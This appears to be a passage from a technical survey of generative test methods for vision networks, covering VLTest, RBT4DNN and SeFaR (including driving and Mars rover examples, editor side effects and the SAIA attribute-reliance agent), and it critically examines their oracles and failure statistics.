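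For the text, VLTest uses one language model to paraphrase the sentence and another to substitute individual words. Automatic filters then discard changes that probably alter the correct answer. VLTest tests the model on the remaining images and sentences separately, then starts the joint tests with pairs in which the model passed both parts.

A different vision-language model, Llama 4 Maverick, serves as the test oracle. It first decides whether the changed input still has the original correct answer, without seeing the reply from the model under test, and then judges that reply. A joint failure is attributed to the combination if all three changed inputs keep the correct answer and the model under test fails only on the joint one.

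Duan and colleagues used VLTest to test models that match captions to images, judge statements about pairs of images, and answer questions about images. They tested two models per task, with 100 seeds per model and 1,000 joint tests per seed. Across all types of test, the oracle confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In most of the unconfirmed cases, the correct answer had changed.

Of the 110,152 apparent joint failures, 77.5% passed every check. Checking the joint input alone ruled out 19.7%, and checking the separate changes ruled out a further 2.8%. In 8.3% of cases, the image change and the text change each preserved the correct answer separately but altered it when combined, so checking each change separately isn't enough.

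The 2.8% understates how useful the separate tests are. VLTest ran them first and paired only changes for which the model had given an accepted answer. When Duan and colleagues paired the same changes at random, about 15% of the joint tests contained a change that the model had already failed separately. A tester who ran only joint tests could easily blame those failures on the combination.

VLTest found between 91 and 197 attributed joint failures per 1,000 joint tests, depending on the task and model. The same pairing method found about three quarters as many when the changes came from Sinvad and TextFooler, a tool that substitutes synonyms. On four general-purpose models, including the older commercial GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, VLTest found between 112 and 250 per 1,000. These figures are counts of failing inputs, and several inputs may fail because of the same fault.

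Nine graduate students checked samples of the results and agreed with 92% of the attributed joint failures for caption matching, 90% for statements and 95% for questions. Because there were fewer than 40 examples per task, the true rates could be as low as about 75%.

A combination can cause a failure in two ways. Each change may push the model part of the way towards a wrong answer, or the changes may affect each other. To distinguish these cases, Duan and colleagues calculated a margin, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. If the effects simply add up, the joint margin should be

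image-only margin + text-only margin − original margin

Suppose the original margin is 2.0 and the separate changes reduce it to 0.8 and 0.9. The predicted joint margin is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2.0 = −0.3, so adding the two effects is enough to explain the failure. If the separate margins are 1.5 and 1.2, the predicted joint margin is 0.7, and a wrong answer on the joint input means that the changes interact. Only 16.5% of the attributed joint failures with usable scores were interactions. In the rest, the separate reductions added up to a failure, much as they did with the frames, eyebrows and light for the glasses detector.

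VLTest therefore shows which combination of edits is needed to cause a failure, but each edit is much coarser than a change to one style channel. Replacing 15 codebook entries throughout an image can alter its colours, textures and shading together. A tester would have to keep the reworded question and replace the entries one at a time to learn which of these changes made brown donuts look yellow.

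## Generating tests from features named in words

DETECT finds a sensitive style channel, then works out what it changes. A tester can instead first write down the features that matter and then ask a generative model for images that have them. This way the features have names from the start, and the description can also supply the test oracle.

### From a traffic rule to a verdict

Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, generate tests from written requirements of the form "If precondition, then the network shall postcondition". The precondition describes the input, and the postcondition limits the output. One of their requirements comes from the Virginia Driving Code, which forbids drivers to follow another vehicle too closely:

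If another vehicle is in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead, then the network shall not accelerate.

This requirement is deliberately weaker than the law. Ten metres is shorter than any gap the usual two-to-four-second rule allows, and the requirement forbids accelerating but doesn't require braking. A network that violates it therefore breaks the law, but a network can satisfy it and still follow too closely.

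The network under test takes a camera image from a driving simulator and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. Nobody can define "in the same lane" in terms of pixels, so RBT4DNN trains a diffusion model on examples.

The tester first breaks the precondition into glossary terms, which are short phrases that are true or false of an image. A program then labels the training images with these terms. For driving images, it uses a scene graph, a diagram of the objects in a scene and the relations between them, and follows the links outward from the car that carries the camera. If that car is in lane 1 and another car is in lane 2, which is to the left of lane 1, the other car gets the label "in the lane to the left". For animal photographs, a vision-language model answers questions such as whether the animal has feathers.

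Next, the program keeps only the training images that meet the precondition and captions each with the precondition's text. It uses them to fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image diffusion model. The fine-tuning leaves Flux's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so it can work with few images. Fine-tuning took about 82 minutes per driving requirement on one graphics processor. Without it, Flux generated cars driving the wrong way and changed the camera's vertical perspective.

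Finally, the tester prompts the fine-tuned model with the precondition, starting from new noise each time, and runs the network on the resulting images. The test needs no labelled seed. An acceleration of zero or less passes and anything above zero fails, so the oracle accepts any safe response, from hard braking to coasting.

### Failures that miss the precondition

A failure counts against the network only if the image meets the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four datasets: MNIST digits, celebrity faces, driving scenes and ImageNet animals. For the 19 requirements in the first three datasets, they trained a classifier for each glossary term and used the classifiers to check 1,000 images per requirement. On average, 91.9% of images met the precondition. The average for driving was lower, at 82.3%, with individual requirements ranging from 65% to 97%. Some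 of the misses were classifier errors. The wavy-hair classifier was right on only 70.8% of its test images, partly because of human labelling errors in the dataset.

On MNIST, Mozumder and colleagues also tried two existing methods, DeepHyperion-CS and a generator that rotates, shifts, blurs or brightens images. Neither was designed to produce digits that fit a precondition such as "The digit is a 7 and is very thick", and neither did so often. The researchers left both methods out of their search for faults, so the study doesn't show that RBT4DNN finds more faults than they do.

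In that search, RBT4DNN produced failing tests for 17 of the 19 requirements. Several of the researchers looked at 30 failing images from each of the ten test sets in which fewer than 90% of tests passed. They judged all 300 images realistic, and most met the precondition.

The exception was the requirement that the network accelerate when the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. All 30 failing images showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate.

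The study's summary hides this problem. It reports false-positive rates below 11.5%, but it calculates them as

share of failures that miss the precondition × share of tests that fail

For the green-light requirement, multiplying 100% by 11.3% gives 11.3%, the share of all tests that are false alarms. A tester who wants to explain the failures needs the first factor, the share of failures that are false alarms, and 100% is its worst possible value.

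Mozumder and colleagues traced the problem to the images used for fine-tuning, some of which showed vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead. The diffusion model had apparently learned to include a vehicle without learning the distance. After they removed those images and fine-tuned the model again, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that test's image also did not meet the precondition. The green-light requirement therefore has no confirmed failures, although it is one of the 17.

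A failure can also reveal a badly written requirement. The network often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, but the red light in the failing images was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add "within 25 meters" to the precondition.

One test on ImageNet required three classifiers to label any animal with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs as some kind of insect. When all three failed, the most common wrong answers were "cardoon" and "daisy". One of these images shows a moth on a daisy, so the answer matches something in the image, and the developer has to decide whether it counts as a mistake.

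The researchers found this explanation by looking at the images and the wrong answers. RBT4DNN supplies only the precondition, which can't explain why some images fail, because the passing images meet it too. For example, when a classifier missed people's glasses, the researchers compared failing and passing faces and suspected that gender played a part, but they didn't test this. A tester could write one requirement for men with glasses and another for women with glasses, then compare the failure rates. However, the two groups would also differ in hair and makeup, so even a large gap would show only an association between gender and failure.

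### Down the tree from vehicle to colour

SeFaR, which Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, built on RBT4DNN, edits existing images instead. It starts with images on which the network satisfies a requirement and changes features that should make no difference. The network is robust if, for every input x and every feature f in a set F,

(P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))) ⇒ (P(x′) ⇒ Q(N(x′)))

Here N is the network, P is the precondition, Q is the postcondition, x′ is x after an edit to f, and ⇒ means "if … then". F contains only features that are irrelevant to P. If the network satisfies the requirement on the original image, it must also satisfy it on the edited one. The output may change. For example, a network may brake harder for a truck than for a car, as long as it doesn't accelerate. If an edit accidentally removes the vehicle, the precondition no longer holds, so the network can't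 fail the test.

The tester arranges the features in trees that run from general to specific. Part of the tree for the vehicle in front looks like this:

- VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)
- Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)
- Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)

With "or", several of the listed features can apply at once, while "xor" allows at most one. The underscore allows unlisted features. The tester must also keep the precondition's own features out of the tree. For example, if the rule forbids passing a stopped school bus, it no longer applies after an edit that turns the bus into a sedan.

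To test the rule about following too closely, SeFaR started with 100 images that met both the precondition and the postcondition. It used Qwen-Image-Edit, a diffusion model that follows written editing instructions, to replace the vehicle in front while keeping the rest of the scene. It made ten versions of each image and kept those on which the network accelerated.

SeFaR then showed a vision-language model each failing image next to its original. The model reported whether any of the listed features, such as colour or type, had changed, and then described any other differences. Since the model might write "Blue" for one pair and "Dark Blue" for another, SeFaR converted the descriptions into vectors and grouped those with similar meanings. It took the largest groups as the suspected features.

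In the next round, SeFaR edited the original images again, changing only the colour or only the type. The failing colour edits produced groups for green, blue and teal. Teal wasn't in the tester's tree, so SeFaR added it. Among the types, trucks appeared in the most failures. SeFaR could then ask for a green vehicle or a truck specifically and measure how often the network failed:

| Edit to the vehicle in front | Tests that failed |
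|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |
| Green truck | 25.5% |

The average failure rate for the vehicle tests was 10.8%. Blue vehicles and trucks failed at about that rate, and only green stood out. Green trucks failed less often than green vehicles in general. The study gives no separate rate for teal.

SeFaR also tested a network that marks large rocks in greyscale photographs from NASA's Mars rovers. The network missed the rocks in 2.4% of the images to which SeFaR had added a dust storm, but never failed because of strong winds or sun glare. None of the available photographs showed a dust storm, but "Dust Storm" was in the tree from the start, unlike teal.

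Listing dust storms as a specific kind of weather was important. When SeFaR prompted the editor to change the weather without specifying a kind, the editor produced mostly strong winds, and the network passed every test. SeFaR's procedure allows a tester to drop a feature once the network has proved robust to it, so a tester who dropped weather then would have missed the failures in dust storms. Mozumder and colleagues instead went on to test each kind of weather separately.

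### What the failure rates include

The evaluation covered the driving network, the Mars network and an experimental NASA rover's detector of traffic cones and pedestrians. On average, 93.4% of the edited images met the precondition, with 91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the experimental rover and 99.7% for Mars. Classifiers checked the driving and experimental rover images, and a vision-language model checked the Mars images.

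On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. This figure excludes combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round found no failures, such as background changes for four of the seven driving requirements, so it overstates how often the edits caused failures across all the combinations tried. The researchers ran no other test generator for comparison and only provided a table of which abilities each type of method has.

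The precondition figure also doesn't show how many of the failures are valid. At the average rates, 66 of 1,000 tests would miss the precondition and 163 would fail, so up to 66 of the 163 failures could be invalid. This concern is realistic because every failure that the RBT4DNN study inspected for the green-light requirement came from a test that missed the precondition.

In the SeFaR study, background edits for that same requirement had the lowest precondition rates. Mozumder and colleagues looked at samples and concluded that the images were fine and the classifiers were too strict. But they also note that the green light wasn't always clearly visible in the original image. If the light can't be seen, not accelerating is weak evidence of a fault in the network.

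Changing the whole background caused far more failures than changing the vehicle. One requirement forbids steering left when the car is already in the leftmost lane and not in an intersection. The network broke it on 90.3% of the images with a new background. Narrower edits had less effect: 29.1% of tests failed after a lighting change and 26.7% after a change to a traffic-light pole. When SeFaR changed both, 51.3% failed, which Mozumder and colleagues see as a sign that combined changes amplify the network's weakness. But if the two edits caused failures independently, one would already expect

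1 − (1 − 0.291) × (1 − 0.267) = 0.480

or 48.0%. The observed rate is barely higher, so the two changes need hardly interact at all.

The researchers considered two explanations for the very high failure rates after background edits: the images didn't meet the precondition, or the network wasn't robust. Another possibility is that the editor may have redrawn so much of each scene that it no longer resembled the simulator images used to train the network. Running the network on images that the editor was prompted to return unchanged would show how many failures come from the editor alone.

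The oracle's cut-off could matter too. On a straight road, the correct steering angle is close to zero, so a tiny shift to the left is enough to turn a pass into a failure. The study reports how many tests failed but not how far the car steered.

### Edits that change more than their name

To blame a failure on green paint, the tester has to assume that the edit changed only the paint. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* how often this assumption fails with current editors. Changing a car's colour can also redraw the background, and removing a sign can alter the lighting of the whole scene. They trained an editor to avoid unrequested changes, but this reduced pixel changes outside the target area by only 8.4%.

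*Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) reports similar problems with methods built on Qwen-Image-Edit, the family of editors that SeFaR uses. One edit altered a woman's appearance although the instruction did not concern her, and the base model sometimes shifted the viewpoint considerably. A shifted viewpoint is especially problematic when a requirement concerns distance, because a vehicle 9 metres away may then appear 12 metres away.

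SeFaR's precondition check can detect a vehicle that has moved out of range, but not a brighter road or a redrawn building. Checking whether the requested change was made wouldn't detect these either. In the medical-image experiments of *Beyond Target Scores*, one editor added fluid around the lungs at nearly every step, as requested, but other findings in the image changed too. Another editor distorted the ribs. Mozumder and colleagues measured whether SeFaR's edits kept the precondition, but not what else the edits changed.

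They also didn't measure how accurately the vision-language model describes the differences between two images. If the model misses a shadow that appeared along with the green paint, for example, the shadow will never be considered as a possible cause of the failure.

Even accurate descriptions can mislead because SeFaR, like HUDD and SAFE, leaves out the tests that passed. In one analysis, blue accounted for 69% of the failing pairs, but only 11.3% of blue vehicles caused a failure in the later test.

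SeFaR may never name some features. The underscore let it discover teal, but only because the tester had already listed colour and the vision-language model could name teal. A network might instead respond to a faint texture that nobody would think to describe. SeFaR can also miss rare features because it follows up only the largest groups, but it keeps the remaining failing images, so a person can still look through them.

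### Editing the suspected feature again

The later rounds of SeFaR provide better evidence of a cause than the groups do. A group shows only that many failing images contain green vehicles, whereas the later rounds test the effect of the color by making the vehicle green in the original images and counting the failures.

The blue vehicles are a partial control. The same editor made them from the same kind of instruction, so side effects common to all colour changes can't explain why failures are three and a half times as common with green vehicles. A side effect specific to green could still explain it, for instance if the editor also tints the road green. Or the network may have learned to accelerate at green lights and now responds to green anywhere in the scene.

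Two more edits, neither of which the study reports, would help separate these possibilities. The tester could take a failing image and change the vehicle back to its original colour. If the network still accelerates, something other than the green paint is responsible. The tester could also leave the vehicle unchanged and add green elsewhere, perhaps on a roadside sign.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues automated this sort of follow-up in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). Their agent, SAIA, uses a language model to propose a feature that a network may rely on, then generates and edits images to test the idea. It then checks its conclusion by generating new images with and without the feature and comparing the network's scores. If the scores don't differ as expected, it revises the conclusion and starts again. For one teddy bear detector,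 SAIA first concluded that the network relied on educational settings. In the new images, bears that a child was interacting with scored highest, so SAIA narrowed its explanation.

To test whether SAIA's conclusions are correct, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score when there is no beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the detectors' scores better than descriptions from agents that didn't check their conclusions, and SAIA's predictions improved from round to round. The advantage was smaller when another language model picked the description closer to the truth. For detectors with strong dependencies, it picked SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

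SAIA had more trouble when a detector relied on two features. Five detectors needed both features, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both for four of them. Five others needed only one, and SAIA identified both for just one of these detectors. Li and colleagues think it stopped searching after finding the first feature. Detectors that need only one feature are also harder to test, because removing the wood changes nothing if the beach is still there. They also warn that the language model may bias SAIA towards familiar explanations, and that low-quality generated images can limit the tests.

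The SeFaR study includes no comparable test with planted dependencies.

### What the tester has to supply

Methods that start from words and methods that use style channels need different things from the tester:

| | DETECT | RBT4DNN | SeFaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | The attribute to recognise, such as glasses | Requirements and a glossary | Requirements and trees of irrelevant features |
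| Images | A few thousand to adapt the generative model | Labelled examples that meet each precondition | Examples on which the network satisfies the requirement |
| Generative model | A StyleGAN for the domain | A text-to-image model, fine-tuned for each requirement | A ready-made image editor |
| Access to the network | Gradients, or 9,088 extra runs per image | Outputs only | Outputs only |
| Use of a vision-language model | To judge whether a changed feature is relevant | To label training images, for some datasets | To describe what changed |

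SeFaR uses a ready-made editor, but this doesn't always avoid the work of fine-tuning. The driving and experimental-rover datasets had too few suitable images to edit, so SeFaR first fine-tuned a generative model for each requirement, as in RBT4DNN, to make the originals.

SeFaR needs someone to list at least the general feature to vary, such as the colour of the vehicle, while DETECT can find that a feature such as eyebrows matters without anyone naming it first. But SeFaR can edit whole street scenes and Martian landscapes without a StyleGAN trained on them.

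The person who writes SeFaR's tree also decides which features are irrelevant. This helps in specialised fields such as medical imaging, where Chen and colleagues, who built DETECT, don't trust general vision-language models to judge relevance. But SeFaR still needs such a model to describe what changed, and a model that can't judge which features of a medical image are relevant may not describe the image accurately either.

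Edits to a style channel are also easier to repeat than edits requested in words. DETECT can add the same amount, or half as much, to the same channel on every face and measure how the output changes. An image editor asked ten times for a green vehicle may return ten different greens, each with its own side effects.
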